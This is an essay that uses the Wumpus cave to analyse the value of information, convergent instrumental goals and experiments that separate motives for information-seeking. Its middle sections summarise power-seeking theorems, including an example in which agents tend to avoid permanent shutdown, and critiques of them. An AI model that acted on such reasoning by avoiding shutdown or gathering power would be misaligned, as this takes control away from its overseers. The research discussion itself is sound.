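In Chiarandini's example, an agent made the square ahead safe by shooting into it. The same method works at the fork if the pit is replaced by a wumpus that is equally likely to be in A or B, and the agent has its arrow. The agent shoots into A and then goes through A to the gold. After losing 10 points for the arrow, it scores 1000 − 10 = 990 points, wherever the wumpus was.

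A scream after the shot would reveal where the wumpus was, but hearing it is worth nothing here, because a deaf agent would make the same shot, enter the same square and also score 990. The whole gain comes from control, meaning what the shot does to the cave.

A small change to the fork reverses this. Suppose the gold is behind B only, and the agent can shoot into A but not into B. A scream now means that B was already safe, and silence means that the wumpus is in B. An agent that can hear collects the gold half the time, for an expected score of 500 − 10 = 490. A deaf agent would still face an even bet on B after shooting, so it would save its arrow and expect 0. The entire 490 is the value of information, because killing a wumpus in A does not make B safer.

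In both versions, a gold seeker shoots into A, so an observer who saw only the shot couldn't tell whether it was an epistemic action. The comparison with a deaf agent shows whether it was. The same method works for other percepts. For example, an agent that couldn't feel breezes would gain nothing from the detour at the pit fork.

### A test that needs no numbers

The structure of a problem is sometimes enough to show that an observation is worthless. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove a criterion for this using causal influence diagrams, which have one node for each fact about the world, one for the decision and one or more for the score. A link from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and a link into the decision means the agent observes that fact before choosing.

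An observation is material if the best achievable expected score falls when we remove its link to the decision. A fact X has value of information if it would be material once we added a link from X to the decision, D. The test is to add that link, hold fixed the decision and everything else the agent observes, and check whether any open path still connects X to a part of the score that the decision can affect. In symbols, X has no value of information if:

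X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here Pa^D stands for everything the agent observes, U^D stands for the parts of the score that the decision can affect, and ⊥ means that no open path connects the two sides. If a path's two links at a node run in the same direction, or both lead out of the node, holding that node fixed closes the path. If both links lead into the node, the path is closed unless we hold fixed that node or something it affects, directly or indirectly.

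At the pit fork, the pit's location affects both the breeze and the score. The path from the breeze through the pit's location to the score is open, so the breeze can have value. If the agent already has a map showing the pit's location, the path is closed, so by this test, too, readings are worthless in a fully visible cave.

The head-to-head rule explains how information about one square can become useful for a decision about another. Suppose the gold is just past (2,2), each square has an independent 0.2 chance of a pit, and somebody offers to tell the agent whether (3,1) contains one. Before the agent has visited (2,1), the answer would be worthless, because the risk in (2,2) would stay at 0.20 either way. After feeling a breeze in (2,1), the agent puts the risk in (2,2) at 0.56 and would leave. If it then learned that (3,1) has a pit, the risk in (2,2) would fall back to 0.20 and going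 in would have an expected score of 600. There is a 56% chance that (3,1) has a pit, so the answer is now worth about 333 points. In the diagram, links from the two pits meet at the breeze, and observing the breeze makes information about one pit relevant to the other.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the test catches every case that the diagram alone can settle. If a path is open, the fact has value for at least one set of numbers, but its value in a particular problem may still be zero. For the agent that only wants to leave, the path from the breeze to the score is open because the agent could enter A and die there. We need the actual scores to see that it never would. The scream in the first arrow example also passes the test but is worth nothing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

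They also treat control separately. An agent can have a reason to control some fact as a means to its score only if a chain of links runs from its decision through that fact to the score. For the deaf hunter, such a chain runs from the shot through the wumpus's death, but none runs through the scream, because a deaf agent's later moves can't depend on it.

The test for information covers one decision at a time, and only facts that the decision doesn't affect. It applies to the choice between A and B, but not directly to the earlier choice to make the detour, which determines whether there will be a reading. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the result to several decisions by proving that a test Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000 is complete in the same sense for soluble diagrams. These include the diagrams of agents that remember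 everything they have observed and done.

### What short-sighted planners miss

*Agent Design Space* calls an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. At the pit fork, the useful reading is two moves away, so such an agent sees that the first move loses a point and gains nothing. One remedy is to treat going there, sensing, coming back and choosing as a single step. But this still fails when readings are useful only in combination.

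Suppose the agent has walked from the start through (2,1) and (2,2) to (2,3) and has sensed nothing on the way. In (2,3) it smells a stench and feels no breeze. The wumpus is equally likely to be in (1,3), (3,3) or (2,4). The agent has no arrow left, and it knows that the gold is in (2,4). It can safely enter (1,2) to check (1,3), or (3,2) to check (3,3).

| What the agent does | Expected score before the cost of the detours |
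|---|---|
| Enter (2,4) at once | 333 |
| Take the reading in (1,2) only | 333 |
| Take the reading in (3,2) only | 333 |
| Take both readings | 667 |

If the agent enters (2,4) at once, it gets the gold with probability two-thirds and dies otherwise, for an average of 333 points. If it goes to (1,2) first, one time in three it smells a stench, which means the wumpus is in (1,3), and it collects the gold safely. Otherwise the risk in (2,4) rises to one half, and the agent's expected score is 0 whether it enters or leaves. The average is still 333, so this reading alone is worth nothing, and the same is true of the reading in (3,2). With both readings, the agent knows whether the wumpus is in (2,4), so it gets the gold two times in three and leaves unharmed the third time. The pair is worth 333 points and takes at most six moves, but an agent that evaluates the readings one at a time will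 reject both and take a one-in-three risk of death.

Noise can cause the same mistake. If the sensor at the pit fork is wrong 15% of the time, with independent errors, the first reading is worth 700 points. A second reading is worth nothing if the agent has to choose straight after it, so a myopic agent stops after one. If the two readings agree, the agent sticks with the choice the first reading favored, and if they disagree, it is back to even odds and an expected score of 0. But after a disagreement, a third reading is worth 700 points again. Disagreements happen 25.5% of the time, so a plan that allows for a third reading is worth 178.5 points more than stopping after the first, before subtracting the penalty for sensing.

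A planner that looks many steps ahead can also miss the value of information if it ignores what it will observe along the way. Such a planner chooses a whole sequence of actions using only its present belief. At the pit fork, it would assume it will be just as uncertain after the detour as before, so it would value the detour at −4. It always computes the right-hand side of Good's inequality, choosing one act for all results, so no observation can look worthwhile to it.

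*On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* uses this fault to measure what an observation is worth. For each action, it calculates the value to a normal planner and subtracts the value to a planner that will never observe anything again. At the pit fork, the detour is worth 996 to the normal planner and −4 to the other, so the reading is worth 1000. Removing only the next observation wouldn't work as well. An agent in the cave that missed a breeze could turn on the spot, which has no penalty here, and feel it then, so the difference would be zero.

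The essay tests the measure in a three-by-three maze. The agent starts at the top, between two possible goals, and can find out which is the real one only at the bottom. Reaching the right goal earns 1 point, and reaching the wrong one loses 10. The agent's first two moves are downward, away from both goals. For each move, the best two actions are equally good for a planner that can't observe, so the essay attributes the agent's choice to the information alone.

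The essay also reports that the measure credits an action with everything the agent may learn later. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the action itself reveals anything. On the first move, going up has an estimated information value of 4.1, nearly as high as the 4.5 for going down. The agent learns nothing at the top, but it can still go down afterwards. The same would happen at the pit fork. A pointless two-move walk before the detour would have a value of 994 to a normal planner and −2 to one that can't observe, a difference of 996.

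## When information is useful for many different goals

The reading at the fork is worth 1000 points to an agent that wants the gold and nothing to one that only wants to leave. If knowledge is a convergent instrumental goal, most agents should benefit from information, as the first one does. We can check this with a goal sweep, in which we repeat one situation with many different final goals and count the goals for which the benefit of an observation outweighs the penalty for making it.

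### Running the sweep at the fork

A goal sweep changes only the scoring rule and keeps the cave, the agent's position, its belief and the available observation the same. The sweep below uses four goals. Two require the agent to get past the fork, one can be achieved on the near side, where every square is known to be safe, and the last is just to leave. Fetching an object earns 1000 points, and death still loses 1000. As before, the figures leave out the moves that the plans share.

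| Final goal | Best score without the reading | Score with the reading | Gain after a four-move detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the gold from beyond the fork | 0 | 1000 | 996 |
| Fetch a lost helmet from beyond the fork | 0 | 1000 | 996 |
| Fetch a lamp from the near side | 1000 | 1000 | -4 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | -4 |

The detour is worthwhile for two of the four goals, so the reading is useful for more than finding gold. But half is well below the 90% of goals that GreaterWrong's article suggests as a rough threshold for convergence.

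The result also depends on the pit being deadly. If the hazard in A or B were a dead end instead, a wrong guess would waste two moves, one in and one out, and the agent would guess wrong half the time. The reading would save one point on average, so the detour wouldn't be worthwhile for any of the four goals. The agent would be just as uncertain as before, but it could easily correct its mistakes.

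### A goal that may come later

An agent that wants to leave has no use for the reading now, but it might have one later. Suppose that, with probability q, somebody will later send it to fetch something from beyond the fork, and that this is its last chance to take the reading. The reading is worth 1000 points if the agent is sent and nothing if it isn't, so its expected value is 1000q. The detour lowers the score by four points, so taking it raises the expected score when q is above 0.4%.

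Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a formal problem of the same kind, in which an AI system doesn't know its objective until a human communicates it. Until then, the system maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Turner uses this to study how a system can avoid side effects that would interfere with an objective it hasn't yet received. The same reasoning gives the agent at the fork a reason to collect information.

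The 0.4% threshold is low because the reading is cheap compared with what is at stake. Here is how it changes with the numbers.

| Situation | Value of the reading if the later goal arrives | Cost of the detour | Probability of the later goal needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fork as described | 1000 | 4 | above 0.4% |
| The detour takes 40 moves | 1000 | 40 | above 4% |
| The later prize is worth 100 points | 100 | 4 | above 4% |
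| Pit in A with probability 0.1, otherwise in B | 200 | 4 | above 2% |
| Pit in A with probability 0.001, otherwise in B | 2 | 4 | the detour never pays |

The assumption that this is the agent's last chance to make the detour matters even more. If the agent could make the same detour after receiving the later goal, it should wait. The detour takes four moves either way, but an agent that waits will need to make it only with probability q. Going now is better only if the reading would later take more than 4/q moves, which is 400 moves when q is 1%. An agent that expects to be able to get information when it needs it therefore has little reason to gather it in advance, though it has a much stronger reason if, for example, it is about to lose its ability to sense breezes.

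The threshold also isn't evidence of convergence, because a single goal with enough at stake can justify gathering information in advance, even when most goals give no reason to. Suppose an agent will receive one of 100 equally likely goals, and only one of them lies beyond the fork. The reading has an expected value of 10 points and the detour uses up four, so the agent gains six points on average by taking the detour, even though the reading is useless for the other 99 goals.

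### How to count goals

The share of goals for which the detour is worth taking depends on how we list the goals. If we replace the goal of fetching the lamp with eight separate goals, one for visiting each of eight safe squares, the detour is worth taking for two goals out of 11. If we replace the gold with ten coins in the same place and treat each coin as a separate goal, it is worth taking for 11 out of 13. The cave and the reading are the same in both cases. We could weight the goals so that the ten coins together count as much as the gold did, but we would need a reason for choosing those weights.

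*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* generates goals by shuffling rewards, which avoids the need for a handpicked list. A reward function gives each state of the world a number, and rearranging those numbers among the states in every possible way produces a family of goals. One action counts as better than another for "most" goals if, in every such family, it is the better choice for at least as many goals as the other action is.

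In the paper's example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room works the same way, except that the agent can stay in only one of its states. If the states are relabelled, the options on the left therefore match some of those on the right, and shutting down matches only one option on the left. The paper proves that when options are nested in this way, the action that leads to more of them is better for most goals. So going right is usually better than going left, and either is usually better than shutting down.

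The paper also measures power as the average score an agent can achieve across a range of goals, adjusted to exclude the reward for its current state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent in the lower state of the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. These figures depend on how likely each goal is. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

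Thorstad objects that the count also depends on how we divide the world into states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it only does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of the options in both rooms, so by the same theorem most goals favour going there. Thorstad sees two possible responses. We could accept the conclusion, which would give us an easy way to make agents harmless, because most of them would choose Dreamland. Or we could reply that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, but then we would have to give up the method of counting that produced the original result. Splitting the lamp goal into eight goals at the fork raises the same problem.

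He also argues that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about that agent. One that values being shut down above everything else will shut down, even if most shuffled versions of it would not. Similarly, an agent that only wants to leave the cave won't make the detour, no matter how many other goals would justify it.

An observation could help with most goals without most agents making it. Thorstad calls the claim that it would help with most goals "goal realization" and the claim that most agents would make it "goal pursuit". He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about fairness and other people. A goal sweep concerns only goal realization, so we need an experiment to find out what agents do.

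### Agents with nothing to find out

Even if we settled how to count goals, these theorems would still leave out the value of information. In the model behind *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the agent chooses each action based on its current state, so it must always know that state. Chance may affect where an action leads, but sensor readings are worthless, as they are in a fully visible cave. The theorem therefore has no direct bearing on whether agents with different goals would look for hidden pits.

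If we included the pits by treating each possible belief as a state, shuffling would attach rewards to the beliefs themselves. Some goals would reward an agent for being certain that the pit is in A, and others would reward it for not knowing, whatever happened to it in the cave. These agents would value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, so the count would mix up the motives that the cave is supposed to help us separate.

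According to Thorstad, most later theorems about power-seeking build on the same model. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) is an earlier exception that studies resources. It divides the world into regions, and the agent chooses an action in each region at every step. Actions can use up or produce resources, and the agent's resources determine which actions it can take. The agent's score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region.

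Their central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need some resources to start but never leaves the agent with fewer, and at some point produces more. Suppose the agent doesn't care how that region ends up, and could use resources from it to get a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

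They illustrate this with a world made of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. It can burn a one or a zero to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns everything in the region it doesn't care about, except perhaps a single digit.

The agent in this model knows from the start where every one and zero is and exactly what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the agent is "more or less omniscient". Their definition of a resource is broad enough to include technology, but resources in their model make new actions available. A map of the pits wouldn't do that, because the agent at the fork can already walk into A or B. The map would help it decide which to choose, and an agent in their model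 never needs that help. They suggest that a version with more limited agents might reveal an incentive to seek information about logical truths that are hard to compute, but they leave that for future research.

### Random goals and free information

The model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) allows the agent to be ignorant. It represents a decision as a tree in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. In such a tree, an unseen pit is a chance event that comes after the agent has chosen its route. A sensor reading moves that event before the choice, so the agent can choose differently for each result.

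Each strategy in the tree produces a lottery, which is a probability for each final outcome. In the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions of power, an agent gains power if it keeps every lottery it could have had before and adds new ones. The agent's goal is a random set of scores for the outcomes, drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, leaves every assignment of scores possible and gives zero probability to all outcomes scoring the same. An option is weakly convergent if an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to choose it. These claims must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

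Tarsney proves that gaining power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent, then applies the result to information. As in Good's theorem, the agent can always ignore free information, so it keeps every lottery it had. Tarsney's result extends the idea from one agent with one goal to agents whose goals we don't know.

We can use Tarsney's approach to consider many more goals at the fork. We'll ignore the penalty for moves and consider three outcomes: getting the gold, dying, and leaving with nothing. Without the reading, the agent can guarantee that it leaves with nothing or, by trying A and then B, that it dies, but it has at best an even chance of getting the gold. With the reading, it can guarantee any of the three, which Tarsney calls absolute power.

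If the agent's goal is random, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The reading helps only if the agent likes the gold best, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise the agent is indifferent to a free reading, and Tarsney assumes that an indifferent agent chooses at random. The agent therefore takes the reading with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The free reading is strictly convergent, but it helps only a third of random agents. Among those that rank death last, it helps half, as in the first sweep.

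This reasoning fails when getting the reading lowers the agent's score. After the detour, the agent can no longer leave with a full score, so it has lost an option as well as gained some. How many random agents would still take the detour depends on how their scores are distributed. The next table assumes that each outcome's score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the standard scoring, death and the gold are 2000 points apart, so the four points lost on a four-move detour correspond to 0.002 on this scale.

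| Price of the reading | Share of random agents that would pay |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | none |

Other distributions give different results. Tarsney contrasts easy-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly ideal, with hard-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly worthless. At the fork, an easy-to-please agent might give two of the three outcomes a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. It can already avoid the outcome it dislikes, either by leaving or by entering, so the reading has no value to it. A hard-to-please agent gives a score of 1 to a single outcome. If that outcome is the gold, the reading raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. If taking the reading lowered an agent's score by 0.1, a third of the hard-to-please agents would still take it, and none of the easy-to-please ones would.

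Tarsney uses the same contrast to prove that no complete ranking of options can be convergent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome would rule it out, for an expected score of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one would make that one more likely, for an expected score of 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know something about the distribution its goal came from.

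In the cave, this means that convergence on seeking information is easiest to prove when an observation is free, which it rarely is. Tarsney defends the idealisation by arguing that Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free. He also says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Having knowledge and seeking it

An agent may also need to have knowledge to be good at many tasks, regardless of how it got it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, consider goals made up of several sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. They assume that, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that we can then work out from the agent's choices the probability P that a given action leads from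 one state to another, with an error of at most:

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to take an action many times from the same state, and its first move commits it to getting a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. A capable agent will usually pick the more likely goal. By repeating the choice with different values of k and seeing where the agent switches, we can estimate how often the action has that result. If the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, we can estimate a probability of 0.2 to within 0.06.

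Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent this general must have learned a model of its world. They also prove that an agent that only has to achieve immediate results need not have learned one. So an agent needs such a model to achieve a wide enough range of longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to the standard cave, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other, and a dead agent can't reach any other state. But suppose falling into a pit only sent the agent back to the start, and nothing in the cave could be used up. The agent always sees which square it is in, and we can treat the pits in one fixed cave as part of the rules that determine where each move takes it. An agent that did well at many long goals in that cave would have to have learned where the pits were.

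An agent that has learned how its world works did not necessarily seek out that information. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random moves in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions, so the agents did not choose any of their observations. As the agents became able to handle longer goals, the researchers could recover more accurate models of these worlds from the agents' choices, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

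The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent without full observation would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents with partial observations, provided that δ is below one half. The extended result is still about the probabilities of moving between states, not about which state the agent is in.

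Cifuentes points out that the result is counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach any state, so after its first move it can achieve these goals as well as possible without using its observations. It can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the states themselves, it might not need to know how the world works.

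Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false. The Wumpus world has such a penalty, and its pits make random wandering fatal. Without that penalty or any risk of death, an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and never take a step to find out where it was.

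## Designing an experiment that separates the motives

A goal sweep shows how many goals make the detour at the fork worthwhile, but not why a particular agent takes it. The experiment has to separate four explanations. The agent may want the reading for its present goal, or it may expect later goals for which the reading will be useful. It may value information itself because its objective includes an information bonus, a term that rewards learning whether or not the score rises. Or it may have no real motive and take the detour out of habit, or by accident because its choices are noisy.

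Habits of this kind are easy to find. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies how language-model agents explore when information has a cost. It mentions that ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds, always asks one round of clarifying questions before it starts. Someone who saw only one exchange couldn't tell whether the program asked because the answers mattered or out of habit.

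### Setting up and running the cave

The experimenter first fixes the cave generator and the scoring. Every cave contains the fork from the earlier sections, including the sensing square two moves away, where a breeze means that the pit is in A. The rest of the cave can vary. Half the caves should be mirror images of the others, so that an agent that always turns left isn't mistaken for one that seeks information. The agent also has to know the rules, either from the experimenter or from training on many caves from the same generator. An agent that wrongly believes the pit is almost always in B has a good reason to skip the detour.

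The experiment also needs a rule about later tasks. Suppose the experimenter tells the agent that there is a 1% chance of a second task beyond the fork, and that a wall will block the sensing square by then. Without the wall, an agent that cared about the second task would do better to wait until it knew it needed the reading.

The next step is to compute the ideal agent's choice, which for a gold seeker at this fork is to take the detour. This calculation also shows whether a layout can separate the motives. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* tested its measure of information value in two small worlds as well as the maze described earlier. In a five-by-five grid where the agent had only a noisy signal of its own position, every move revealed about as much as any other. In a four-by-four grid with a possible goal in each of three corners,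 the most informative moves also led towards a goal. An observer couldn't attribute a move in either grid to information seeking alone. The sensing square therefore has to lie off every sensible route to the gold.

An ideal agent is sometimes the wrong standard. The same essay describes a 1994 study in which Tetris players moved pieces away from an obvious gap and then back again. The moves looked wasteful but helped the players think. A forgetful agent in the cave might likewise return to a square to recheck whether there was a breeze. That would be a sensible way to pursue its present goal, so the experimenter should either give the agent a record of its percepts or include its poor memory in the calculation.

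The experimenter then runs the agent and records whether it enters the sensing square and what it does afterwards. A gold seeker should go through B after a breeze and through A otherwise. The agent's later moves matter because agents can collect information without using it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that language-model agents consistently discovered highly relevant information in their surroundings and then ignored it. Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute for watching what it does. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the models' intention to explore, as stated in their reasoning, did not track how much information they then gained.

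After that, the experimenter changes one feature of the situation at a time.

### Four controls

One control is to replace the goal with one that the reading can't help the agent reach. The agent scores points only for leaving the cave, and everything else stays the same. If it took the detour only to get the gold, it should stop taking the detour.

Psychologists call their version of this test outcome devaluation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an animal that learns to get two foods by two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain, and then eats as much as it likes of one of them. If it keeps working as hard as before for that food, the action counts as a habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice with limited training passed the test, pressing the lever less on days when they had already had their fill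 of the reward.

When a change of goal fails to take hold, the unchanged behaviour can look like habit. In several earlier experiments, people ate a snack until they were full, and most of them went on pressing a key to earn more of it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour and 36 changed it much less. Participants whose ratings showed that they had taken in the new values less fully also tended to change their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. In the cave, an agent that missed the new instructions would keep taking the detour and look curious. The experimenter can check for this by giving it the new goal in a fully visible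 cave and seeing whether it simply leaves.

The second control keeps the sensing square but makes its percept random. The agent feels a breeze there half the time, regardless of where the pit is. The experimenter tells the agent this, because an agent that still trusted the breeze would have a good reason to go there. The reading is now useless for any present or future goal.

An agent's behavior from here depends on the kind of information bonus it has. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes the noisy TV problem. Early curiosity programs rewarded an agent for observations it had failed to predict, so it could keep watching a source of pure noise indefinitely. Later ones rewarded the agent for getting better at predicting, which is impossible with pure noise. An agent with the first kind of bonus would keep visiting the random square, while one with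 the second kind would lose interest.

This control also has a laboratory counterpart, contingency degradation, in which the experimenter breaks or reverses the link between an action and its reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason in its title not to rely on this test alone.

For the third control, the experimenter announces that no later task will follow. There is good evidence that people respond to such a change. In the Horizon Task, a gambling game with two slot machines, the experimenter dictates a player's first four plays, and the player then has either one free choice or six. With one choice left, nothing the player learns can help later. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) report in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* that an ideal player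 would give up 3 units of expected reward to try the less familiar machine when six choices remain, and nothing when one remains. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 1,392 players in *Random Exploration is Random* and found that they also would give up more with six choices left than with one.

But their choices also became more erratic. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the first free choice, and the networks were right 81% of the time when it was the only free choice and 73% when five more would follow. If an agent in the cave makes fewer detours after the announcement, some of the drop may therefore come from steadier choices and not from later goals. The experimenter can allow for this by making the same announcement in caves where the percept is random. A drop there can't be due to the value of the reading.

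The last control is a larger penalty for the detour. A four-by-four cave has no room for a detour of several hundred moves, so the experimenter penalizes entering the sensing square instead. The table shows the predicted behavior for each motive under the four controls, assuming that motive is the agent's only reason for the detour. As before, q is the probability of a later goal beyond the fork.

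| Motive | Swap the goal | Make the percept random | Announce no later task | Raise the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present goal | stops | stops | continues | stops above 1000 points |
| Expected later goals | continues | stops | stops | stops above 1000q points |
| Information itself | continues | stops if the bonus is for learning, continues if it is for surprise | continues | stops above the value of the bonus |
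| Habit or noise | continues | continues | continues | habit continues, noise may decrease |

### Why one control is not enough

If the agent stops when the goal changes, we know that it wanted the reading for its present goal. If it continues, it may have any of the other three motives. If it stops visiting the square when the percepts are random, we know that it was after information, but not whether it wanted the information for the gold, for a later task or for its own sake. With the announcement, we can identify only an agent that was thinking of later tasks.

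An agent that will give up at most 10 points for a reading it doesn't currently need might think there is a 1% chance of a later goal, or it might have a bonus worth 10 points. The announcement separates these explanations, because only an agent motivated by the possible later goal would then stop giving up points for the reading.

No two rows of the table match across all four controls. A bonus for surprise and a habit are the hardest motives to separate, since an agent with either one keeps seeking information under the first three controls. The agent with the bonus will stop once the toll exceeds what the surprise is worth to it, whereas the agent with the habit will continue.

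Agents can also have several motives at once. Suppose an agent expects a 1% chance of a later goal and also gets a learning bonus of 20 points per reading. In the next table, one feature changes in each row, and the result is the most points the agent would give up for a reading, including the points lost on the walk.

| Present goal | Later task | Percept | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | possible | real | a little over 1000 |
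| Leave | possible | real | 30 |
| Leave | none | real | 20 |
| Leave | none | random | 0 |

The drop from 30 to 20 is the value of the reading for later goals, and the drop from 20 to 0 is the bonus. An experimenter who used only the original four-move detour would have seen the agent take it in the first three rows but not the last, concluded that it valued information for its own sake, and missed its other two motives. So the experiment has to combine the controls and vary the length of the detour within each combination.

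Even the full set shows only how an agent behaves. Amayuelas and colleagues want to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems with certain parts, including a model of their surroundings that they improve as they act and use to decide what to investigate. When nobody can inspect a system's workings, they say, the right conclusion is that curiosity has not been demonstrated, not that it is absent. By that standard, an agent that gave up 20 points in the third row would show that it values information it can't use, but not how it comes to value it.

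### A precedent with people

Bennett, Bode and colleagues built most of these controls into one experiment in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016). In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for the result, they chose one of two sets of five cards and watched the cards turn over, one every three seconds. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were random. Participants knew the result was already fixed and their choice of cards had no effect on it. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won.

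At the highest price, choosing the informative set reduced a participant's expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5. Someone who cared only about money would have been indifferent when the information was free and would never have paid for it. The 40 participants in the first experiment chose it in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of the money available to them, compared with about 11% if they had bought it every time. They chose it more than half the time when it was free and less often as the price rose, but they still sometimes bought it at 5 cents. A second experiment with 40 new participants produced almost the same figures, 43% and 2.8%.

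The design rules out the first two motives. Participants couldn't use the information in the current round, and in the next round they again decided only which cards to watch.

Noise is harder to rule out. Bennett and colleagues tested whether people chose the informative set in more than 0% of rounds at each price, but people who sometimes pressed the wrong key would pass that test too. Their comparison of two models is better evidence. Both models allowed for random errors, but only one included a dislike of remaining uncertain. That model fit 37 of the 40 participants better, and it still fit better overall when they left out the free rounds. They also found no significant change in people's preferences over the seven blocks of the experiment. If participants had been buying information only to learn how the game worked, they should have bought less of it in the later blocks.

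Bennett and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the choices alone whether people liked knowing or disliked not knowing, since both predict the same behaviour. The difference doesn't matter here, because either one would be a way of valuing information itself.

A larger experiment suggests that some of what people pay for isn't information. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, had 565 people choose between gambles, some of which came with a cue that revealed the result early. The cue couldn't help them win money, but they were willing to pay an average of 1.00 cent for it, or 17% of what a typical gamble was worth. They would pay 1.06 cents when the outcome was uncertain, and still 0.72 cents when all four possible outcomes were the same and the cue had nothing to reveal. Bromberg-Martin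 and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted confirmation that the money would reach them, or just something extra to look at. An experimenter who had tested only uncertain gambles would have attributed the whole 1.06 cents to a desire for information, even though people would pay about two-thirds of that for a cue that gave them none.

People will sometimes accept pain to get information they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could learn the result of a coin flip early by accepting pain. They did so in nearly half the trials even when the pain was strong, and more often when it was mild. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* also found that people wanted useless information, but wanted it less as it became more expensive. These results don't establish what an artificial agent will do, but they show that the controls can identify a motive that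 ordinary tasks conceal.

### Faults that would spoil the experiment

Several features that are reasonable in a teaching exercise or a training program would ruin this experiment. The most obvious is a reward for something the experimenter wants to observe. If killing the wumpus is part of the objective, as in Temple University's version, a stench stays relevant even after the gold is swapped for another goal. If the agent scores points for entering new squares, even an agent that couldn't feel a breeze would make the detour for the points.

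A reward for learning causes the same problem. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, trained neural networks to ask questions about images and other data. The reward combined a score for the task with a score for how much each answer improved the network's predictions about the data as a whole. This suited their aim of producing efficient searchers. But if one of these networks took the detour in the cave, we couldn't conclude that its goal had led it to seek information, because its designers had rewarded the seeking. Such an agent would be more useful for checking the procedure. Before testing an agent with unknown motives, the experimenter could build four agents, each with one known motive, and see whether the controls identify them correctly.

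Some programs end the run as soon as the agent reaches the gold. The agent then doesn't need a safe way home, so the readings it takes on the way in are less valuable. Ending the run there also removes a good opportunity to distinguish the motives. Once it has the gold, an agent with no later task and no information bonus should walk straight out, whereas one with a large enough bonus will keep exploring.

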